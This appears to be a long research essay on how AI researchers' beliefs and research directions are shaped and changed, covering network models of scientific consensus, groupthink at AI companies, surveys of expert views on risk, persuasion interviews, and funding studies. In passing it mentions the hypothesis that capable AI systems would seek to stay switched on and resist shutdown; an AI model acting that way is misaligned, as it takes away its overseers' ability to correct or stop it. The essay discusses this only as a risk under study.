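Researchers can converge on a wrong answer without feeling any pressure to conform. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with computer models published in 2007 and 2010. In one example, an established method works 50 per cent of the time and a new one 50.1 per cent, but nobody knows that the new one is better. In each round, researchers who currently favour the new method try it a number of times and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs according to the laws of probability. Researchers who favour the old method keep using it, so they produce no new evidence about the new one.

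If all researchers hear from one another, one run of bad luck with the new method can persuade them all to drop it, and then nobody tests it again and discovers the mistake. If each researcher hears from only two neighbours, bad news spreads slowly, and someone is usually still testing the method when the results improve. The loosely connected group takes longer but is right more often. Zollman found that stubborn researchers can protect a field in much the same way, although a field that is both stubborn and loosely connected may take too long to agree.

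The history of stomach ulcers is the usual example. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) recount that an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation and in 1984 produced strong evidence for it.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) argues that Zollman's result holds only in a narrow range of settings, where the two methods are almost equally good, there are few researchers and each round produces little evidence. If one method is clearly better, or if there are many researchers or plenty of data, a tightly connected group is about as reliable as a loosely connected one and reaches its answer sooner.

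Their reply matters for AI because parts of the field differ in how many researchers they have and how strong their evidence is. Thousands of people work on making models more capable, and they can often tell within days whether a new training method improves a score. Open preprints probably do little harm there and speed everyone up. Far fewer people study whether a model will still behave well once it is more capable than its overseers, and their evidence is much weaker, which is closer to the conditions in which Zollman's worry applies. Persuading one of them to stick with an approach that everyone else has dropped could be very valuable. For the same reason, the companies' growing secrecy, despite its obvious drawbacks, may keep researchers working on a few more approaches.

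### Do people inside AI companies think alike?

The evidence from inside the companies is anecdotal. The journalist Jasmine Sun has held long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies, both friends and strangers. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Sun said that nearly all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea what career advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected few jobs to be left. They differed much more about why they were building the technology. Some were optimistic about what it would do for people, some thought it was coming regardless, and some wanted to secure their own future. A few didn't mind AI systems replacing humans in charge, though Sun did not think this view was common.

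Sun also described a social penalty for caution in Silicon Valley, where "doomer" has become a low-status label. Sun thinks the label discourages young people from working on safety, although technical safety research suffers less because eminent scientists have endorsed it. If this is right, some of the conformity happens before people join a company.

Critics sometimes go further and describe the leading companies as one social circle, whose members date, share houses and keep the same assumptions when they change employers, and in which certain opinions are unthinkable. Staff who have responded publicly accept part of this description. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao agrees that the companies' cultures overlap and that people often move between them, but says that capabilities and safety researchers mostly go to different parties. Leogao has argued to colleagues that slower progress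 would be good, and regards the plentiful pushback as ordinary disagreement. An employee of an AI company agreed with several opinions on a list of supposedly unthinkable ones, including that the people now working on AI are the wrong people to be making decisions about it, and said that such views weren't rare among colleagues.

People who argue on public forums are more likely than most to argue at work, so their experience may not be typical. Still, they describe disagreement openly, as did the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, whereas Janis's theory predicts that group members will suppress it.

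A company can ignore its employees' views without silencing them. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a LessWrong post, argues that bankruptcy is the worst financial outcome a company can face, so even the end of the world would be no worse for its finances. In the post's example, a company must choose between a 10 per cent risk of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the risk. The post then examines how the company could do so even if every employee would prefer to lose the market share.

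Hiring is one way a company can end up with staff who don't oppose a risky option. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent but people's estimates vary widely. If the company ends up with people whose estimates are low, its staff will sincerely believe the option is fine. Another way is to dismiss anyone who objects. Each employee can see that a replacement would do the work anyway, so objecting seems pointless unless many do it together. A third way is to divide up information. If recognising the danger takes three facts, and three teams each hold one and rarely talk, nobody will recognise it. This is a company-wide hidden profile, and it can arise without anyone planning it.

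The post offers these as possibilities and does not measure how much any of them matters. Leogao's reply in the comments comes closest to a check, but it is one person's impression of one company. Leogao considers selective hiring very real, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave because they are stressed or feel sidelined. Firings seem less important, with only one arguable and complicated case. Teams do fail to talk to each other, but leogao attributes this to the company's size and doubts that it explains why people aren't worried. Leogao thinks most colleagues see the work as a job, don't take the risk of extinction seriously, and probably don't really take the prospect of human-level AI seriously either.

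Leogao gives more weight to resources. People get promoted for work that is obviously useful to the company, so safety research does much better if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. Another commenter adds that many employees accept their company's risks because they think a less responsible rival would take its place. The commenter finds it worrying that people at so many companies believe this about their own.

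If leogao is right, groupthink is a smaller problem at AI companies than selection, indifference and incentives. The remedy for groupthink is to get people to say what they think, which helps less if the people who would have objected never joined.

### Persuading one member, several, or the leader

One persuaded employee on an otherwise unanimous team is in the same position as the student in Asch's experiment. Because of selective hiring, they will probably leave eventually, and someone less worried will replace them. In the leverage formula, that means a small k and a small d. The prospects are better if a colleague already has private doubts, since the two can then support each other, or if the employee can prove something the others don't know, such as that a model fails a particular test every time anyone runs it.

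When there are several converts, it matters a great deal whether they work in the same team. Ten converts in one team of 24 make up 42 per cent of it. Spread over ten such teams, they make up 4 per cent of each, and in Centola's experiment minorities several times that size had no lasting effect.

Reaching the threshold is harder than it sounds, though. Suppose a campaigner talks to all 24 members of a team and has a one-in-five chance of converting each, the figure invented for the earlier table. The campaigner can expect about five converts, one short of a quarter of the team, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting six or more. If the chance of converting each person rises to three in ten, the chance of getting six or more rises to about 77 per cent. A modest improvement in persuasiveness therefore more than doubles the chance of success, while a half-hearted campaign may have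 no lasting effect. This calculation assumes that converts are as stubborn as paid confederates, but most people with careers to consider are less stubborn.

The experiments on leadership suggest asking a research director to hear objections before stating a preference, and to ask each person in the room what they know that the others may not. This is a smaller request than asking the director to change the company's plans. A director who thinks the worries about AI are overblown might still agree to it, because it should improve decisions of every kind. It would make later attempts at persuasion by anyone in the room more likely to succeed, but it wouldn't redirect any research by itself.

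Changing the plans themselves takes authority over resources. Leogao writes that leaders struggle to make employees care about or believe particular things, and that getting teams to talk often doesn't change what they do without a lot of work from higher up. A persuaded leader can therefore change what several hundred people work on without changing what they believe. If that leader is replaced, the staff will have little reason of their own to continue.

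## Surveys of AI researchers and attempts to persuade them

Staff who already agree with a departed leader's plans have a reason to continue them. Surveys give some idea of how many AI researchers hold the views that campaigners want to spread. A few studies have tested whether a conversation or an essay changes those views, but almost nobody has checked whether the researchers' work changed too.

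### What company staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, compared with 5 per cent of US workers, think AI will by then be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work.

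The list had eight tasks, starting with everyday emails and including discoveries. For each task, respondents said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use AI for it.

A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes how the two polls differed. The polling firm Morning Consult drew the adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff, from every department, and did not weight their answers. The public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. The analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, the figure for Nobel-level discoveries was 44 per cent instead of 39. These differences fall far short of explaining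 the 52-point gap.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI and probably not in their theories about the economy. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) gives a sense of the staff's experience, reporting that by August 2026 Anthropic's AI agents were logging six times as many working hours as its employees. People who supervise half a dozen agents all day have little need for an essay to persuade them that the agents are capable.

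Selection could also produce this gap. People who expected rapid progress had more reason to join Anthropic, and those who stay have a financial interest in its success. If experience changed the staff's minds, showing sceptics what a model can do should persuade them too, but the survey offers no evidence that anyone changed their mind if the company mostly hired people who already expected rapid progress.

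The questions concerned capabilities, the use of AI at work and the job market. A 91 per cent majority, which would leave about two doubters in a team of 24, also suggests that people inside a company think alike about these subjects, but they may still disagree about what the company should study. Similarly, the researchers Jasmine Sun spoke to had forecasts that were much more alike than their reasons for doing the work.

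An employer's own research may shape its staff's beliefs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed people on how much AI tools changed the value of their work. Respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, for example, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. If METR is right, shared evidence led members of a group to think alike and more cautiously than their peers, which Janis's theory doesn't cover.

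Insiders beyond Anthropic are also more hopeful than the public. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Wiblin in September 2025 that the two groups see AI very differently. In Pew's surveys, 56 per cent of US-based AI experts but only 17 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds wide gaps between experts and the public on employment, the economy and healthcare.

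### What researchers believe about risk

Surveys that cover researchers across the field are smaller or older than Anthropic's. The newest source of regular data is LEAP, a panel of more than 300 AI scientists, company staff, economists and policy specialists. Its members have underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 per cent on the hard level of a programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems. Experts who were this far off might well reconsider how urgent safety research is, though the test result will probably do more to persuade them than any campaigner.

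*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent people may fail to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried.

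Explaining the ideas may make more researchers worry, but those who already worry also have more reason to read about safety. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these two effects. It does suggest that many researchers haven't both heard and rejected the arguments, contrary to the claim that nearly everyone in the field has made up their mind.

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, dates from October 2023. It was answered by 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which reduces the worry that the sample was biased. But those who answered could still have cared more or less about the subject than those who didn't, even if the two groups were similar in seniority or country.

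One version of the key question asked what probability respondents put on future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent, so a minority gave very high numbers. When another version specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. A narrower scenario can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and different respondents saw each version, so the wording may have had a large effect.

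Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Anyone who claims that a good argument moved researchers' timelines by ten years has to show that the effect is larger than the effect of rewording the question.

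The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey a year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The two samples weren't identical, but a shift of that size suggests that researchers change their views in response to what models do.

Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had at the time. This majority included many optimists. About two thirds of all respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

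Most researchers surveyed in 2023 already accepted a version of the claim that safety matters, at least when answering required no sacrifice. This weakens the case for putting much effort into convincing researchers in general. The survey did not ask what they would give up for safety, such as a tenth of their team's processors.

### Guessing what colleagues think

*Introducing LEAP* initially confused experts' own forecasts with their guesses about other experts' opinions. It stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into weeks or days. A reader pointed out that members of the LEAP panel had instead estimated what share of the panel would, when the time came, say that this scenario matched reality best. Someone convinced that progress would be slow could still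 have answered 23 per cent if they expected some colleagues to disagree. The institute changed the wording in its report.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, and for many of these they also estimated how many of their colleagues would agree. These estimates are much more useful because they can be compared with the colleagues' real opinions.

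One statement was about scaling, the strategy of making models larger and training them on more data. The claim was that existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed, but they had predicted that 47 per cent would. A researcher who doubted scaling would therefore have expected to be in a bare majority, when more than four fifths of respondents did not agree with the claim.

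This is pluralistic ignorance, and it can affect what people work on. A doctoral student who thinks reviewers are keen on scaling may choose a topic to suit them, although most of the reviewers have doubts. Correcting the mistake helps campaigners only if most researchers privately agree with them. In 2022, publishing the 17 per cent figure would have encouraged people who thought scaling had limits, and the success of ChatGPT a few months later made many of them look wrong.

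The figures also depend on who replied. The target population was researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, and about 5 per cent of them responded. If enthusiasts for scaling were less likely to respond because they were busy training models, the true share was above 17 per cent, and researchers' estimates of their colleagues' views were more accurate than they seemed.

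About three quarters of respondents agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction. Many researchers were therefore tolerating influence they disliked, and they could have learned from the survey that most of their colleagues disliked it too.

### Interviews and reading lists

The best direct evidence on persuasion comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, while at Stanford. Most had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Gates asked what they expected from AI, then argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates also answered the researchers' objections, and the conversations usually lasted less than an hour.

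Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. In *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023), Maheen Shermohammed and Gates report that 51 per cent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

These numbers are large for an hour's talk and probably overstate its effect. People who agree to an interview about the future of AI are more curious than average, and some may have answered favorably to be polite to the person who had interviewed them. There was also no comparison group. AI made striking progress during 2022, so researchers whom Gates never met were presumably changing their minds too. "Something new at work" might mean a new project, or only reading two papers and mentioning them to colleagues.

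Gates then worked with Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, on a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appeal to researchers. They gave 28 authors from leading conferences essays and talks to rate by how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Participants most liked *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that larger systems can behave in ways that people could not have predicted from smaller ones. A long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked last. Participants generally preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, and were less keen on several that are popular with people who already work on AI safety.

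The finding is plausible, but one of the better-rated items was a talk by Gates, which participants may have been reluctant to rate poorly. With so few participants, one or two strong opinions could also reorder the middle of the list. The larger problem is that ratings measure how much readers like an essay, and they may like it because it doesn't challenge their own work. Gates and Burns did not follow up on whether anyone changed projects.

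No randomised trial appears to have tested whether persuasion changes what machine-learning researchers later work on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard University. Such an audience's opinions are a poor guide to those of researchers, because responses to the same statement vary so much between groups. According to the study, 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey.

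*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, the experts most often mentioned relying too heavily on theory, being insular, and putting people off with extreme or strange-sounding views. This matches the ratings in the pilot study. Six experts thought that if the movement prevented a disaster, it would do so partly by spreading a safety mindset or safety tools among AI developers. Two of the six suggested demonstrating what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

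Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, distrusted this whole approach. She told the interviewer that many in AI safety think like an elite that can steer the technology through private deals. She cited the movement's part in founding OpenAI and Anthropic, which rested on the theory that these companies would choose to build AI safely. She preferred to inform the public and let it press governments to act. Her objection applies at least as much to courting chief executives as to talking with individual researchers, and her own strategy competes with both.

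The interviewer picked participants for seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took extinction from AI seriously to some degree. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential safety organisation that several participants criticised. The counts are therefore best read as a list of views some experts hold, with little indication of how common each one is.

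### How decision-makers see their own power

If most researchers already favour more safety work, the obstacle may be the people who could approve it. In a questionnaire for *Levers of Power* that took about fifteen minutes, Mackenzie and colleagues asked twelve decision-makers to rate their own influence over how their institutions are run, and to describe whom they meet and how outsiders can reach them.

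Most respondents felt able to bring about change, but some individual answers complicate that finding. The senator reported little influence over the people he works with, and a policymaker at an AI research institute reported minimal influence within the organisation. Yet the study cites a national senate as a place where people describe having the power to make major changes. Both could be true, since a senator might shape a law without swaying many colleagues. A civil servant who was too worried about exposure to answer most of the questions still said that members of the public could get in touch. These answers make it hard to know what respondents meant by calling themselves influential or accessible.

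If the answers had been consistent, and nine of twelve randomly chosen decision-makers had said they felt powerful, the true share among all decision-makers could still plausibly lie anywhere between 43 and 95 per cent. But the researchers chose these twelve people for the considerable power they already held, and do not claim to have found a general pattern. The respondents' jobs also had more to do with how institutions use or govern AI than with what a frontier company researches.

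The study's most useful observation is about motives. An executive at a large international technology company described making some decisions for the good of society, while an academic weighed projects by their cost-effectiveness. Mackenzie and colleagues infer that it is better to learn what a particular person cares about than to assume it from their sector. The executive's account is a reason to try appealing to the public good, though one person's description of their own motives doesn't refute the economic model of a purely profit-seeking employer.

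### From a changed belief to a changed research programme

A researcher who comes to believe that AI is dangerous still has to decide what to do about it, and experts disagree. In FAR AI's interviews, the most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's insides to work out how it produces its answers. Six of the 17 interviewees favoured it and two were against it. Four preferred testing how a model behaves from the outside. Three wanted AI development to slow down, and one opposed this. People who share a belief about the risk can therefore favour different kinds of research, or want less of it.

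Researchers who already want to help may benefit more from advice on what to work on than from another argument about extinction. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and likelihood of yielding results. The study warns that without such a ranking, newcomers and funders may crowd into the most visible laboratories and fashionable methods, and neglect work that would achieve more. But if everyone followed the ranking, they could also crowd into the areas it rated highest.

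Gates's follow-up allows a rough check on the earlier table, which assumed that a week of effort has a one-in-five chance of redirecting a researcher. Suppose an interviewer can arrange and hold ten conversations a week, and 15 per cent of the researchers, or 1.5 a week, do something new at work. If one in ten of those makes a lasting change of direction, a week's effort redirects 0.15 researchers on average, not far below the table's 0.2. If only one in a hundred does, the figure is 0.015, and the organisation becomes the better target even when persuading it takes fifty weeks. The better route therefore depends on the share of these researchers who make a lasting change, which Gates's study came close to measuring.

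The number of researchers who change topic surely depends on where they work. A professor can start on a new problem at once, while an engineer at OpenAI must first get computing power for it and a doctoral student needs a supervisor's approval. Grants can remove some of these obstacles, though scientists may demand a lot of money to change topic.

Gates's interviewees have had four years to publish, so someone could find out without another survey by comparing their papers since 2022 with those of similar authors from the same conferences whom Gates never contacted. The comparison should include everyone Gates invited, so that the curiosity of those who accepted is not mistaken for an effect of the interviews.

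## Natural experiments on losing, moving and redirecting scientists

Economists can use scientists' sudden deaths to separate one scientist's influence on colleagues from other factors, because nobody chooses when such deaths happen. Each death is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one factor and so lets them estimate its effect. Economists would learn much less by comparing scientists who have brilliant collaborators with scientists who don't, because brilliant people tend to choose one another.

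These studies usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected fields with the change in similar unaffected ones. Suppose a narrow field produced ten papers in the year before its leading scientist died and nine papers a year afterwards. If similar fields whose leaders survived went from ten papers to eight over the same period, the death seems to have added one paper a year. The method assumes that output in both sets of fields would have changed by the same amount if the scientist had not died. Economists can partly check this by comparing the fields in the years before the death.

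### Collaborators who lost a leading scientist

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57, and their 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of US medical schools. It matched nearly all of the coauthors with researchers of similar age and record whose own eminent collaborator had lived, then counted both groups' papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

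After a star scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The drop took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the coauthors were still using the star's last ideas or did not yet need a new grant. Losing a working partner can't fully explain the drop, because most of the coauthors had not worked closely with the star. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them nine years before the death.

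Losing a well-connected friend doesn't seem to explain the decline either. Coauthors did no worse if the star had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The star's former students and coauthors at the same institution did no worse than other coauthors. Those who worked on similar topics to the star suffered most, with an estimated decline of 12.2 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star had been supplying ideas to an "invisible college" of people with the same interests, although they can't rule out other kinds of help, such as recommending their work to journal editors.

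If AI research works the same way, an eminent researcher's influence depends more on shared research interests than on working in the same place. The effect is modest, though, and it concerns how much the coauthors published, not whether they changed topic.

### Outsiders move in

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a later study of the same kind, did look at direction. It examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. The researchers used a US National Library of Medicine program, which finds papers on similar subjects, to mark out 3,076 narrow subfields around the dead scientists' recent work. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who had not died, and left the eminent scientists' own papers out of the count.

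After the star's death, papers by former coauthors fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The coauthors had been writing only about 11 per cent of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, the death would remove about two papers by coauthors and add nearly eight by other people. The study's direct estimate of the overall change is a rise of 5 per cent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

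Most of the new papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field before, rather than from the star's rivals within it. These newcomers worked on the field's mainstream questions but drew on newer research and on research from outside the field. The number of papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so these papers replaced work they would have done in other fields.

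Other people more than made up for the coauthors' missing papers, but they did a different kind of work. Someone who persuades a leading AI researcher to abandon a line of research therefore shouldn't expect it to shrink much. They might still change how people pursue it, perhaps for the better, which a campaigner who wanted less of it may not welcome.

Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a star. The stars had seldom been in a position to shut them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel and another three had edited a journal. After a star's death, outsiders and other non-collaborators published 13 per cent more if the star had been above the median in citations, but only about 4 per cent more if the star had been below it. The influx also seems to have been weaker in close-knit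 fields and where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, though many of these comparisons are statistically weak.

AI went through a similar change without its leading researchers dying first. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) recounts how computer scientists had largely abandoned neural networks by the end of the 1960s in favor of symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. It cites a 1993 history by Olazaran that credits the revival in the 1980s to a new generation of researchers from various disciplines. Weak computers had also held neural networks back, so the newcomers were not the only cause of the revival. Still, the field changed direction without anyone first having to convert the leading figures of symbolic AI.

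Campaigners may therefore use their time better by recruiting outsiders than by arguing with a field's most famous member. If that member is open to persuasion, his or her public support for rival approaches might bring in some of the people who would otherwise enter the field only after the member's death.

### The German dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which it used to expel Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to see how the dismissals affected those who remained. Some had lost many good colleagues and others few or none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their own research.

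The losses had no detectable effect on how much the remaining scientists published, even when the departed colleague had been outstanding. Waldinger had expected to find an effect, according to Clarivate, a company that supplies publication data. He did find that doctoral students whose departments had lost faculty were less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and had worse job prospects.

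The result for professors can be reconciled with *Superstar Extinction*, in which the loss of an eminent scientist reduced other people's output. The American study looked only at coauthors, and the effect didn't depend on whether they worked at the same institution as the scientist. According to another summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, German professors also depended strongly on high-quality coauthors and very little on their departments. Both bodies of work indicate that established scientists learn from their coauthors, wherever they work, and that nearby colleagues may matter surprisingly little.

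The events themselves may also explain some of the difference. A dismissed physicist could emigrate and go on publishing, so former colleagues could still read the new work. The dismissals also freed jobs and laboratory space for those who stayed, which may have hidden some of the damage. Waldinger's result, like the 2010 one, is about productivity, so a department that switched to another branch of physics but published the same number of papers would appear unaffected.

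Waldinger later asked whether German departments lost more output when the government expelled their scientists or when Allied bombs destroyed their buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, an essay on the Progress Forum, describes the results. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10 per cent of its buildings, and only the loss of scientists did lasting damage. This is compatible with the finding that colleagues barely affected each other, because the department lost everything the expelled scientists would have written and struggled to attract equally good replacements, while the remaining scientists carried on much as before.

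On this evidence, a university department acts less like a group than it appears to. It has little influence on the output of its established professors, but it chooses new hires and trains people who don't yet have their own networks. An outsider who wants to influence a department would probably do better to focus on its next two appointments than on the opinions of its whole staff.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

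Funders usually want to move living scientists to new topics, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what that costs. Scientists who apply to the NIH mostly propose their own topics, but the agency also holds competitions on topics it has chosen, such as treatments for opioid abuse, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers measured how similar each competition was to a scientist's earlier papers and looked at who applied. When scientists pass up a large sum because the topic is too far from their own, that gives an idea of how much money it would take to redirect them.

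Elasticity here means how far scientists will move from their past work for a given percentage increase in research funding. The 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a move of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The standard deviation measures the typical spread in how far scientists' new proposals depart from their past work.

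These two figures imply that the scientist started with about $333,000 a year, since four times that is $1.33 million. If every further step requires the same proportional increase, which is only an assumption, the costs look like this:

| Size of the move | Funding needed | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | $333,000 |
| Half a standard deviation | 2× | $667,000 |
| One standard deviation | 4× | $1.33 million |
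| Two standard deviations | 16× | $5.3 million |

On the same assumption, a 10 per cent increase in funding would produce a move of only about 7 per cent of a standard deviation.

One standard deviation is a short distance. The online appendix to Myers's article gives the example of a hypothetical scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The most comfortable next project might be a trial of a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. One standard deviation further away is a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, still in rhesus monkeys. According to the estimate, the HIV-related project would need four times the expected funding of the dengue trial for the scientist to be equally willing to do it.

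Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a one-in-five chance of $2 million is worth $400,000. A foundation that guarantees a grant to a particular researcher can therefore attract them with a much smaller grant than a competition would need to offer. The sums are still large. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million before they would change their topic by 30 per cent, a change he describes as common. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large.

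Money mostly attracts scientists who already work on similar topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) describes a study in which being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose past work was most similar to a competition's topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. The amount of money offered mattered much less. The economic model of academic freedom also predicts this about prizes.

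Winning a grant changed what scientists studied. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers and stayed closer to the chosen topic, but both differences faded after four or five years. A funder who wants a permanent change may have to keep paying, or use the time to train students who will stay in the area after their supervisor leaves it.

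The estimates may exaggerate scientists' resistance. NIH staff told Myers that they often choose topics to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and scientists may have had good reasons to leave those gaps. The money also has to cover real costs, since a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. According to the published article, targeted grants also seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense.

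Scientists are right to expect that moving will be hard. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes research in which papers did worse the further scientists had moved from their previous work, including when they turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. The penalty was the same for younger and older scientists, so the researchers attribute it mainly to the difficulty of learning a new field, and less to prejudice against newcomers. The brilliant outsiders who entered fields after a star's death seem to be an exception, but they chose fields where they had something to offer. People whom a funder or campaigner pushes into a field may do less well.

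Scientists seem more willing to change fields when they can choose the new field themselves. *Off the beaten path*, a working paper on how scientists enter new fields, cites evidence that support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people more than projects, led biomedical scientists to explore new lines of research. The physicist Mark Raizen changed fields with the help of unrestricted money from an endowed chair, and said in Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot* that needing expensive new equipment would have been a barrier. Flexible funding is more useful to a foundation that wants more variety in AI research than to one that wants fifty more people working on a particular safety problem.

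By Myers's figures, a small change of topic costs $1 million a year, but some researchers reported doing something new at work after a single conversation with Vael Gates. Some of those changes were probably much smaller than a move from dengue to a relative of HIV. A good argument can also change which work scientists prefer, while a grant pays them to do something they would otherwise rank lower. Myers's figures are therefore best read as the price of moving scientists whom nobody has persuaded.

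### From universities to AI companies

If organisations shape the people who work in them, AI researchers' work should change when they leave a university for a company. But it is hard to tell whether the company caused a change, because researchers choose where to work and companies choose whom to hire. When a professor joins Google and starts publishing on language models, Google may have changed the professor's interests or hired the professor for an existing interest in the subject.

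Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) used publication records to follow AI researchers into industry. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports their finding that a quarter of those who moved came from the top five institutions in the Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their research papers. Highly cited researchers were more likely to move, as were those in deep learning, the branch of machine learning built on large neural networks. Companies were selecting people who already did the kind of work they wanted, which suggests that individuals bring their direction with them.

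After the move, researchers' citations tended to rise at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed. Jurowetzki and colleagues interpret this as knowledge becoming private, a natural reading given that companies are publishing less. But citations would also fall if the researchers had moved into management or spent their time on products. The result shows that employers affect how far a person's work reaches, but it gives little evidence about whether they change what the person thinks is worth studying.

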